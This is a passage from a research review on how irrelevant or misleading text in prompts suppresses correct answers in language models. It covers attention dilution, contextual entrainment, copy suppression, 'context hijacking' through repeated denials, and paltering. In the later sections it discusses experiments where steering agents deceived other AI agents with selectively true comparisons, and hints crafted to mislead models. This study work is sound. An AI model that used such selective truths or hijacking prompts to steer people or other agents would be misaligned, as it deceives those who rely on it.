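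Dilution accounted for little of the suppression in the heads tested. In GPT-2 XL, undoing it raised the probability of the correct answer by about 4% of its value after a short statement and 15% after a long passage. In the other four models, the change never exceeded 4%. The test covered only the 20 heads per model where the researchers had most reason to expect dilution, so dilution in other heads could add to the effect.

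### Blocking attention

Kukreja and colleagues also tested all the heads in the middle third of each model. When they replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with those from a run without the added text, the correct answer regained 41% to 90% of its lost logit in four of the five models. When they instead blocked these heads from reading the added text directly, the correct answer's logit rose by at most 0.17, whereas the added text had lowered it by about 0.4 to 1.9 in those four models.

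Qwen2.5-7B did not fit the pattern. A short unrelated statement raised its logit for the correct answer, and replacing the outputs gave no clear recovery after a long passage.

The large difference between the two interventions suggests that much of the influence reaches the last position indirectly. Information from the added text may pass into the words of the question, and from there to the last position. *Back to the Question* (2026) found a similar route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Blocking attention from the answer position to distracting images corrected only 3% of the errors the images had caused, while blocking attention from the question's words to those images was much more effective. In one account of the Gemma 3 experiments, bigsnarfdude reports that blocking attention to the steering message brought no improvement. An indirect route might help explain that result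 too.

The drop in the correct answer's logit does not seem to depend on where the unrelated text appears in the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues repeated their main tests with that text after the question or in the middle of it, and the logit fell by about as much as in the original tests.

A narrower block worked better on full tasks. The researchers stopped about ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text in maths problems and document questions. This recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tests, or about 52% using a lower figure that the paper reports for one of the tests in a separate comparison. Adding an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the block raised it to 59%.

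This shows that reading the irrelevant text through these heads does harm, but not that the harm comes from the evidence getting less attention, because the block also removes the irrelevant content. Using the block as a defence requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is irrelevant. When a prompt contained both helpful and unrelated text, blocking a larger set of heads from reading any of that text made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

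### Very long inputs

Attention can also weaken when no single token stands out. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, proved that softmax must spread its weights out as the number of tokens grows. If all the scores in a head lie between m and M, no token among n can have a weight above

e^(M − m) / n

If attention scores span a range of 10, no token among a million can receive more than about 2.2% of the attention. Veličković and colleagues call this effect dispersion. It depends on the number of tokens, so adding one sentence to a short prompt causes almost none. Dispersion also had no visible effect in Liu's test with 32,000 tokens of neutral text.

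They also tested a remedy that divides all of a head's scores by a temperature below one when its attention is too spread out, which makes the weights sharper. They tried it on a small model that had learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. With 256 items, the remedy raised accuracy from 81.3% to 82.1%. With 16,384 items, accuracy was still only 14% even with the remedy.

Sharpening attention could make capture worse. In the nine-token example, a salient token with a gap of 2.2 gets half the attention. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 4.4 and raises the token's share to 90%. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that, at a temperature of zero, a head would attend only to the highest-scoring token, which would reduce accuracy whenever that token was the wrong one.

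### Changes to the design of attention

Several methods stop attention heads from putting weight on irrelevant tokens. One is a gate that multiplies a head's output by a factor the model computes from its current state, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews the main results, which come from Qiu and colleagues. Their gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When they extended the input to 128,000 tokens, beyond the training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, and the ungated model scored 31.7.

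To remove the sinks, the gate has to respond to the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates based only on fixed signals, such as a token's position, left the sinks in place. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports that developers already use gated attention in production models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that gates also make training more stable, but that the variants are hard to compare because there are no standard tests.

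Removing attention sinks does not necessarily reduce distraction. The RULER result concerns inputs longer than those in training, which is a different problem from a short off-target fact. A gate scales a head's whole output, so it can suppress a head that attends only to irrelevant text. If the head attends to both the evidence and a misleading fact, the gate weakens both by the same factor. Removing the sink might even make distraction worse, because added text could otherwise take attention weight from the sink without harm.

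Differential attention targets irrelevant text more directly. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) explains that each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other, which largely cancels text with similar weight in both. If the evidence has weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and an unrelated sentence has 0.3 in both, a full subtraction leaves 0.4 for the evidence and nothing for the sentence. But a fact about Jamalzadeh's second wife closely resembles a question about his first. If that fact had weights of 0.4 and 0.1, it would keep 0.3 and still draw substantial attention away from the evidence.

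## Does the added text push up rival answers?

Added text pushes up rival answers because a language model gives higher scores to words it has just read, and to answers associated with those words, even when the text is irrelevant to the question. The rise is often too small to change the top answer. It also makes the effect of the GPT-2 warning harder to explain, because the branch named in the warning became less probable.

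### Words that have already appeared

Niu and colleagues tested contextual entrainment on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, using four kinds of text. These are examples for the unfinished sentence "Greece is located in".

| Kind of text | Example | Word it could push up |
|---|---|---|
| Related and true | Japan is in Asia. | Asia |
| Unrelated and true | Bananas are yellow. | yellow |
| Random word | Promotion | Promotion |
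| Related and false | Japan is in Africa. | Africa |

The word in the last column became more probable in every model and with every kind of added text. Its probability was typically between 0.001% and 0.1% before the addition, which could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. The random words are the best evidence that appearing in the prompt is enough to raise a word's probability, since their meaning doesn't make them likely answers.

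Entrainment requires only that a word appeared earlier in the text. A better-known kind of copying also requires the words before it to repeat, as when a model that has read "Barack Obama" predicts "Obama" when "Barack" appears again.

False statements made the model more likely to produce the words they contained than true statements did. This was not because they contradicted the correct answer, since a false claim about Japan doesn't contradict an answer about Greece. Meaning must therefore affect the size of the increase, although Niu and colleagues don't show how.

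### Questions about capital cities

The figures for capital cities show that rival answers can rise a lot without doing any harm. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of one country after a statement about the capital of another, then repeated the test with 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads switched off.

| | All heads on, nothing added | All heads on, statement added | 36 heads off, nothing added | 36 heads off, statement added |
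|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the other capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead of the correct capital | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the other capital | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With all heads on, the statement raised the other capital's logit by 4.24 and the correct one's by 1.17. The correct capital's lead shrank from 10.76 to 7.69, so its odds over the other capital fell from about 47,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1. It ranked first throughout. A related fact can also help, as with the language of Argentina, because it shows what kind of answer the sentence needs.

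The correct answer's lead was smaller on other questions. After a related fact, it averaged only 0.97 for the inside colour of a fruit and 1.07 for the constellation of a star. Those leads correspond to odds of less than 3 to 1, so the rival was probably ahead on some individual questions.

Niu and colleagues found the 36 heads by giving every head an on-off switch and training the switches on sample questions. The training rewarded a larger lead for the correct answer and penalised switching off many heads. On new questions, the statement raised the other capital's logit by 0.14 with the 36 heads switched off, compared with 4.24 with them on. It still raised the correct capital's logit.

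These heads do more than copy words. In one test, the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin, which was not in the prompt, ranked second among the possible next tokens, and Moscow ranked fourth. Switching off the heads dropped Berlin to 53rd place and Moscow to 68th. Mentioning Germany's capital was apparently enough to bring up Berlin.

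The heads also varied with the type of question. The search found 30 heads for questions about the languages of countries and 110 for questions about the makers of products, with some overlap between types. A system that relied on these sets would have to identify the type of question first.

Switching off the heads for capital cities lowered accuracy on spelling and translation tasks by at most three points. The effect on other factual questions is harder to judge because some of the altered model's scores are probably wrong. For all 15 types of question, its score is exactly the same whether the correct answer had to be among its top three tokens or its top ten, although the original model's two scores usually differ.

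### Entrainment in larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven models from the Cerebras-GPT family, which range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve

E = a × N^b

where E is the average rise in the distracting word's logit and N is the number of parameters. A positive b means that entrainment grows with size.

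| Added text | b | Change in E when a model is ten times larger | E at 111 million | E at 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | −0.33 | −53% | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related true fact | −0.135 | −27% | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Unrelated true fact | +0.091 | +23% | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.217 | +65% | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The trends went in the same directions in a second model family, Pythia. The first row is not comparable with Niu and colleagues' result for false statements, because the false text here directly contradicts the right answer. For example, "The capital of Germany is Munich" comes before a question about Germany's capital.

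The smallest Cerebras model gives the clearest case of a true statement suppressing a correct answer by promoting a rival. With nothing added, the correct answer's logit was 1.62 higher than the distracting word's. A related true fact raised the correct answer's logit by 1.35 but raised the distracting word's by 7.06, which put the distracting word ahead by about 4.1. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the correct answer still led by 1.00 with the related fact added. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the fact only reduced the lead from 4.93 to 4.37.

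Irrelevant words gain more logit from the context in larger models, and in that sense larger models become worse at ignoring them, as Kukreja, Sah and colleagues conclude. But an irrelevant word is not more likely to beat the correct answer in a larger model, because it starts much further behind. After an unrelated true fact, the correct answer's lead was 3.33 in the smallest model and 5.96 in the largest.

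They also explain the opposite trends by arguing that unrelated text has no content that a model could judge true or false. That holds for a random word, but their unrelated facts include "Dolphins are mammals", which is true. The two groups in the table differ in whether the text is related to the question.

### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea from single words to full replies. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to give that same statement as its reply. For a sentence of L tokens, the measure is

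rise = (1/L) × Σ log(p_with / p_without)

where p_with and p_without are the probabilities of each token with and without the added statement, given the earlier tokens of the reply.

The study covered 26 models from seven families. On factual questions, the average rise in six of them was 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. But at every step of the measurement, the model is given the earlier words of the reply. A model that would never start an answer with "Paris is part of France" can still give "France" a high probability after "Paris is part of". The figure therefore includes both entrainment and ordinary copying of a sequence.

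Liu and Chu also let the models write their own answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three model families they tested both before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to respond to requests. The false statements contained a wrong answer to the question itself.

| Model | Nothing added | Related true statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
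| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Adding the true statement lowered accuracy by an average of 32 points in the base models and only 4 in the tuned models. Some of these losses probably have nothing to do with rival answers. When Liu and Chu gave the tuned Gemma model its own earlier answer as the added text, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, even though that answer was usually correct. They checked whether each reply contained the expected answer, so a reply that continued from the added text without giving the answer would have been marked wrong. Base models are especially likely to continue a prompt with something other than an answer.

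#### Repetition falls with size, but other effects grow

For true statements, sentence-level entrainment fell as models grew. For statements of opinion based on an international survey of values, the rise per token fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. For false factual statements, entrainment rose slightly with size, whereas Kukreja, Sah and colleagues found that the push from false answers fell steeply. Their study measured the chance of one wrong word as the next token, while sentence-level entrainment is based on the chance of a whole sentence.

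Liu and Chu report that "distraction" grows with model size, but they define it as any change in the probability of a reply that differs from the added sentence. In the Qwen3 family, adding a supportive opinion on one subject raised the probability of a supportive opinion on the subject in question by 0.06 per token in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. They suggest that larger models pick up more of a text's topic and style and favour similar replies. The survey questions have no correct answers, so these results do not show that larger models lose more correct answers.

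#### Switching heads off as a remedy

Liu and Chu trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 types of factual question. They identified the heads that at least half of these sets had turned off, which made up between 2% and 4% of each model's heads. The table shows averages across the six models above on these 16 question types, so the starting figures differ slightly from those in the previous table.

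| Heads switched off | Rise per token | Accuracy, nothing added | Accuracy, related true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads for each type of question | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The heads for each type of question accounted for almost all of the entrainment, but switching them off recovered only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost when the true statement was added. Entrainment may therefore cause only a small part of the loss. Switching off the heads also lowered accuracy by nearly seven points when there was no added text, and this damage could hide some of the benefit.

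Switching off the shared heads removed less entrainment but recovered more accuracy, and it worked best in tuned models. The statement had lowered the tuned Llama model's accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%, and switching off the shared heads brought it back to 82.2%. The base Gemma model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, which again suggests that its failures had another cause.

### Recall by association

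A sentence that rules out a wrong answer can make a model more likely to give that answer. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but when "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" is added before the prompt, it answers "Chicago". The added sentence is true and gives no reason to change the answer. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, call this effect context hijacking.

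One denial was also enough for Gemma-2B. Its instruction-tuned version needed another true sentence, that the Chicago River is in Chicago, and LLaMA-7B needed eight copies of the denial.

Jiang and colleagues ran larger tests on 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true answer and a chosen false one. They added either a denial of the false answer or an instruction such as "Do not think of Guam", up to five times. The false answer became more likely than the true one on a larger share of prompts after one addition, and that share grew with more additions. The tests compared only these two answers, so the false answer may not have been the model's top choice every time it was more likely than the true one.

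Entrainment explains part of this, since each denial repeats the false answer. But the attack also worked with words only related to the false answer, such as "France" when the false answer was "French". The model could not have copied "French" in that case, because the word was not in its context.

#### A one-layer model of association

To show how a transformer could work this way, Jiang and colleagues designed an artificial task with a simple solution. Each word in it is a list of m yes-or-no features, which gives 2^m possible words. The task has three steps:

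1. Pick one word at random as the answer.
2. Fill the context with other words that resemble the answer. The chance of picking a word is proportional to e^(−D/β), where D is the number of features on which it differs from the answer and β controls how quickly the chance falls.
3. Have a transformer with a single layer name the answer from the context alone.

In their solution, the attention head gives every word in the context the same weight, so its output amounts to a count of how often each word occurs. The head's value matrix, which determines what the head passes on from the words it reads, then works as the memory. It gives each possible answer t the score

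logit(t) = share of the context that differs from t in exactly one feature

Jiang and colleagues proved that a model of this kind can make its error rate as low as desired if the context is long enough and contains no random words. Models they trained on the task learned something similar. Replacing a trained value matrix with the designed one did not lower accuracy much.

Suppose m = 3 and the correct answer is 111. The words one feature away from it are 011, 101 and 110. The words one feature away from the rival answer 000 are 100, 010 and 001.

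| Context | Score of 111 | Score of 000 | Highest score of any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three neighbours of 111 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus the three neighbours of 000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus the neighbours of 000 twice | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The last row still contains the clues to the correct answer, but it contains more clues to the rival. Neither 111 nor 000 appears in the context, so neither was copied from it. The head's attention is also uniform, so no word has to be salient for this to happen.

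This explanation fits the effect of repeated denials well. The toy model treats "not" as one more word, while each "Chicago" adds evidence for Chicago. Unlike real models, however, it ignores word order. Jiang and colleagues note that the tuned Gemma model can process "not" to some extent, which may be why it was harder to mislead. They present their toy model as only a partial explanation.

### The right category but the wrong answer

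A model's wrong answer can combine the type of answer the question asks for with an association from the added text. Llama-3 gave French as the original language of the film *A Secret*, but answered Japanese when the prompt began with the fact that Honda makes the Honda Civic. The question asks for a language and the added fact suggests Japan, so the model gave the language of Japan. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this class-based misgeneralisation.

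One experiment paired each of about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated facts, for a total of 106 million prompts. The facts changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. For Mistral, 48.0% of answers changed and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%. Most of the changes therefore probably replaced one wrong answer with another, and measuring only accuracy would not have revealed them.

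In about a quarter of the Llama-3 prompts, the model's top answer with the added fact was not among its ten most likely answers without it. Cheng and colleagues examined a random sample of 500 such answers. Of these, 81.6% used some feature of the added text, 84.4% belonged to the category the question called for, and 71.0% did both. Some of these answers were correct because the added text happened to suggest the right one.

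The same pattern appeared when Cheng and colleagues paired 100 facts with 100 questions from each category. Mentioning Honda tended to produce "Japanese" for questions about languages and "Japan" for questions about places, regardless of which film or place the question was about.

They also tracked the top-ranked token at each layer. In the Honda example, it was the category word "languages" in the middle layers, "English" in later layers, and "Japanese" only in the last layer. Cheng and colleagues traced the choice of answer to two competing routes through the model, one drawing on the question and the other on the added text. Disabling important heads in the second route changed "Japanese" back to "French".

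This account fits the Jamalzadeh question better than simple entrainment does. The prompt lists all four countries as options and the model replies with a number, so simple entrainment gives little reason to favor one country over another. The hint mentions a German student and the question asks for a country, which together suggest Germany. But the hint also mentions Geneva, which should suggest Switzerland. Association alone doesn't settle which clue has the stronger effect, and the sentence as a whole describes a marriage to a German woman, which is close to what the question asks about.

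### Why did the GPT-2 warning lower "negative"?

In bigsnarfdude's experiment, the probability of "negative" fell from 16% to 0.4%, even though the warning contained the word "Negative". Simple entrainment and association both predict a rise. In the Cerebras model with 111 million parameters, which is close in size to the smallest GPT-2, a word in the added text gained between 0.8 and 9.7 on average, depending on the kind of text. By association, if a statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago makes "Chicago" more likely in GPT-2, then a warning that negative values are unstable should make "negative" more likely.

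Differences in capitalisation slightly weaken the first prediction. GPT-2 has different tokens for "negative" and "Negative", and it probably splits "NEGATIVE" into pieces. The description of the branch used "NEGATIVE", the warning used "Negative", and bigsnarfdude measured "negative". Exact repetition would therefore favour the capitalised forms, which could have taken some probability from the lower-case one. A reader would treat all three as the same answer, so the experiment should have summed their probabilities.

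If the logit of "negative" stayed the same, the combined weight of all the other tokens must have grown by a factor of about 43 to cause the fall. If "positive" also started at 16% and was the only token to gain, its logit would have had to rise by 5.4, bringing its probability to about 98%. A word that started at 0.1% would have needed a rise of 10.5, far more than the 3.0 that an unrelated fact added to the logit of its distracting word in the small Cerebras model. The warning doesn't contain the word "positive", so entrainment wouldn't explain a rise in that word.

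#### Copy suppression

GPT-2 does contain a mechanism that lowers the score of a word because it has already appeared. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found it in the smallest version of GPT-2, the same model that bigsnarfdude used. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the prompt. For "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
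2. An attention head near the end of the model attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The main head responsible for copy suppression is number 7 in layer 10, counting from zero, and another in the last layer does the same to a lesser extent. McDougall and colleagues removed everything that the main head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head's weights also suggest that copy suppression is its main role. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

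Copy suppression usually improves predictions, but it can also make a correct answer less likely. In one test used by McDougall and colleagues, a sentence mentions John and Mary and stops just before naming the person Mary gave some milk to. The correct next word is "John". Several heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence, and the copy-suppressing heads then make it less likely, though usually not by enough to make the model wrong.

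The conditions for this mechanism seem to be present in the warning experiment. GPT-2 gave "negative" a fairly high probability after the neutral message, so its earlier layers probably favoured the word, and the warning then added another mention of it. The difference in spelling need not prevent the effect. A companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love* by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that the head also suppresses words that differ from the earlier one only in capitalisation, a leading space or a grammatical ending. "Negative" in the warning may even have been a better target than "NEGATIVE" in the branch description, if GPT-2 reads the first as one token and the second as several.

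The main difficulty with copy suppression as an explanation is the size of the fall. Copy suppression reduces the effect of earlier copying, and the studies of entrainment measured the net effect of both, which was a rise on average, including in GPT-2 XL. In the warning experiment, the logit of "negative" fell by about 3.8, so suppression would have had to far outweigh any extra copying. The neutral prompt also already contained the word, so some copy suppression was probably at work before the warning was added.

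Evidence from other models is less direct. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), which tried to reproduce three earlier studies, found that heads that favour known facts over contradictory text suppress copying in general, whether or not the text is false. But McDougall and colleagues found no other head that fitted their description as well as the one in GPT-2, and they could not fully explain what makes that head attend to a word.

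Copy suppression and lost attention make opposite predictions about where these heads attend. If copy suppression caused the fall, the two heads should attend strongly to earlier mentions of "negative", and switching them off should restore much of that word's probability. A calm, uncritical mention of negative values should also lower the probability.

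## Is the model drawing a reasonable inference from being told?

Reasonable inference probably explains part of the effect. A model that lacks the answer to a question can reasonably treat a fact supplied with the question as a clue, and some experiments show that models' responses depend on who supplied a statement and why. But inference can't explain the effect of random words, and nobody appears to have measured how much it contributes in cases like Jamalzadeh's.

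### The argument from relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice held that people cooperating in a conversation follow certain maxims, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists. The maxim of quality is to say nothing you believe to be false or lack evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed that listeners presume any deliberate communication is worth the effort of processing.

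Applied to language models, the argument has four steps:

1. People usually mention things because they matter to the subject.
2. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they learn this pattern.
3. The fact that someone made a statement is therefore evidence, over and above what the statement says.
4. A model that lowers an answer's probability after reading the statement may be updating correctly.

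Suppose that a solution branch has a 0.1 chance of being troublesome. Colleagues warn about a branch with probability 0.6 if it is troublesome and 0.05 if it isn't. After a warning, the chance of trouble is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 0.57

If colleagues were equally likely to warn about either kind of branch, the chance would stay at 0.1. The calculation does not depend on whether the warning is literally true. A remark about old software could be true of every branch and still be informative if people make it more often when something is wrong.

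Emphasis could be evidence in the same way. If 10% of branches are troublesome, and colleagues send urgent warnings about 30% of those and 1% of the others, an urgent warning raises the chance of trouble from 10% to 77%. Whether real models learn such a pattern is uncertain, because urgent wording changed their answers to factual questions only a little.

The second step is also open to doubt. Training text includes exam questions with red herrings and advertisements that mention only a product's strengths. A model could therefore also learn when to expect irrelevant or one-sided statements.

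The fourth step can justify a model's reasoning even when its answer is wrong. A reader who knew nothing about either of Jamalzadeh's marriages could sensibly infer "Germany" from the hint and still be wrong.

### Why the probabilities can't settle it

Suppose people who want to help mention the German marriage ten times as often when the answer is Germany as when it is any of the other three countries. The hint would then affect two readers very differently.

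| Reader | Switzerland before | Switzerland after | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Is nearly sure of Switzerland | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

This matches Hong and colleagues' finding that misleading remarks changed far fewer answers when the correct option had a wide lead. But multiplying the odds of Germany by ten is the same as adding log 10, or 2.3, to its logit. Entrainment or association could raise the logit by the same amount and produce the same probabilities. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to keep the added sentence fixed and change the information the model is given about why it is there.

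A theory of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, offers limited support for the argument. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model implicitly infers which hidden concept produced the examples and predicts accordingly:

p(next text | prompt) = Σ p(next text | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible concepts. Their proof covers an idealised form of text and prompts made up of examples of a single task. It gives a reason to expect that a text predictor will infer what kind of document it is reading. It doesn't involve speakers with reasons for what they say, and it doesn't show that a model gives one off-target fact the right weight.

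Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two OpenAI models against Bayesian standards, one of which is that irrelevant evidence should change nothing. They paired each question with the supporting passage from another, randomly chosen question. On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, and GPT-4o's from 73% to 70%. When the passages came from a different field, such as maths solutions before science questions, accuracy was closer to its level without an added passage.

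The result fits the argument from relevance, since a reader might take a passage from the same field as an attempt to help. It also fits the other explanations, because such a passage shares more words and associations with the wrong answers.

### How true statements mislead a careful listener

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, works because listeners expect relevance. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) had 80 students play the seller of a piece of land, which was worth much more if the buyer planned commercial development. The buyers, who worked for the researchers, did plan this. When the sellers asked about it, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

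| Buyer's reply | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter misled sellers about as effectively as the lie, with no significant difference in either column. Doubts about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, later led to a record of who had collected the data for each study, Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*. In it, three of her four co-authors state that Gino did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know.

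A speaker can also mislead by choosing which genuine results to pass on. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how the tobacco industry did this. In the simulation, scientists compare an action that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better. A propagandist shows policy makers only the results that make the new action look worse. The policy makers update by Bayes' rule on these results and on what they hear directly from scientists. In many runs, the scientists correctly concluded that the new action was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

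Suppose the new action succeeds 60% of the time, and a listener wonders whether the true rate is 60% or 40%. About 17% of trials with ten attempts will have four successes or fewer. Each trial with exactly four successes multiplies the odds in favor of 40% by 2.25, so ten such trials multiply them by about 3,300. A listener who started undecided would end up 99.97% sure that the rate is 40%.

Now suppose the listener learns that the propagandist picked every unfavourable trial out of 60. If the success rate were 40%, about 38 of the 60 trials would have been unfavourable, compared with about 10 if it were 60%. The same ten trials therefore support the true rate, 60%. The policy makers calculated correctly, but they treated a selected sample as a random one.

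#### When the listener knows the speaker's aim

Bayesian persuasion is different, because the listener knows exactly how the speaker is trying to influence the outcome. In the main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), *Bayesian Persuasion*, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time if the defendant is innocent. It therefore points to guilt in

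0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

bigsnarfdude describes this as a sender choosing which true experiments to reveal. But in the model, the prosecutor can't hide a result once the investigation is done, and the judge never holds a mistaken belief about the odds. The judge's accuracy doesn't fall either. Acquitting everyone would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, the judge correctly acquits 40% of defendants and correctly convicts 30%, which is also 70%.

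Extra information can't lower the average accuracy of a listener who reasons correctly and knows how the speaker chose the information, since that listener could always ignore it. TruthTrap's hints roughly halved the models' accuracy, so the models must have reasoned incorrectly, not known how the annotators chose the hints, or both. They may have reasoned sensibly but wrongly assumed that someone had chosen the hints to help.

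A listener who knows a speaker's motives can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom in which a speaker, such as a seller, can prove true claims but may stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent seller has poor goods, every seller whose goods are better than the worst has a reason to speak, and buyers learn the truth. In bigsnarfdude's experiments, an agent that knew a colleague wanted to steer the group could have been suspicious when that colleague never compared the negative branch with the positive one.

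### Is it deception if every sentence is true?

bigsnarfdude emphasises that the steering agents never lied, but that does not mean they did not deceive. Rogers and colleagues classify paltering as a form of deception because the speaker sets out to create a false impression. The people on the receiving end seem to agree. In an online version of the land sale, participants learned what the buyer had known and rated how unethical the buyer was on a seven-point scale. The buyer who paltered scored 4.5, the same as the one who lied, while the honest buyer scored 3.6.

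By this standard, the steering agents were deceptive, because they chose their comparisons to turn the others away from one branch. TruthTrap's hints are also palters, because the annotators selected them to mislead. But a true statement can suppress a correct answer without deception, for example when a search system retrieves a misleading paragraph because it resembles the question.

bigsnarfdude also calls the honest agents rational for acting on claims that they had checked. This is an explanation from reasonable inference, which sits awkwardly beside the same series' claim that a salient message captures attention. It is also incomplete, because confirming a number does not show that the comparison built on it is fair.

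### Effects that no speaker explains

Niu and colleagues found that unrelated sentences and random words slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned one. The random words are the clearest problem for the argument from relevance, because nobody would add "Promotion" to help with a question about where Greece is.

Words may tend to recur in real text, and an odd word may make an ordinary continuation less likely. Someone could cite these points to defend the model's inference as reasonable, but they are about predicting text rather than answering a question. If any shift that helps predict text counts as reasonable, the explanation that the model is drawing a reasonable inference no longer rules anything out.

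The effect can also persist when the prompt settles the question. With TruthTrap's explanation in the prompt, a model doesn't need to guess what the hint implies, yet Llama-3.1-8B still lost many correct answers when the hint was added. In one of the medical cases, that model called a remark a red herring and then used it as a clue. A reader who recognises a remark as irrelevant has no reason to infer anything from it. Claude and GPT-4o lost no accuracy when given both the explanation and the hint, so reasonable inference is a more plausible explanation for their mistakes with the hint alone than for Llama's.

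Tests of instructions to ignore irrelevant information also provide evidence, because such an instruction cancels the assumption that everything in the prompt matters. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the instruction reduced distraction in arithmetic problems, but Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant benefit in medical questions. The instruction doesn't identify the irrelevant sentence, so it may fail simply because the model can't tell which one it is.

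These objections show that inference can't be the only cause, but it may act together with others. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, combines several influences in a model of human readers. The reader reasons about why someone would make a claim and weighs the source's credibility, but is also swayed by how easily similar claims come to mind. Each claim has a salience weight of

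1 + emotion + log(1 + repetitions) + recency

where emotion runs from 0 to 1. A reader who recalls only a few examples gives too much weight to the salient ones. Nothing in this work shows that language models behave the same way, but it illustrates how salience could distort an inference that is otherwise reasonable.

### Changing the source or the selection

An experimenter could test this directly with the Jamalzadeh question by keeping the sentence about Egert word for word and varying a short note before it.

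| Note | If the model infers relevance | If the words alone raise "Germany" |
|---|---|---|
| A historian chose this sentence to help you answer. | Large shift to Germany | Same shift with every note |
| A program chose this sentence at random from an encyclopedia. | Little or no shift | Same shift with every note |
| The person who sent this sentence is usually unhelpful. | Small shift | Same shift with every note |
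| The source also describes his first marriage, which this sentence leaves out. | Little or no shift | Same shift with every note |

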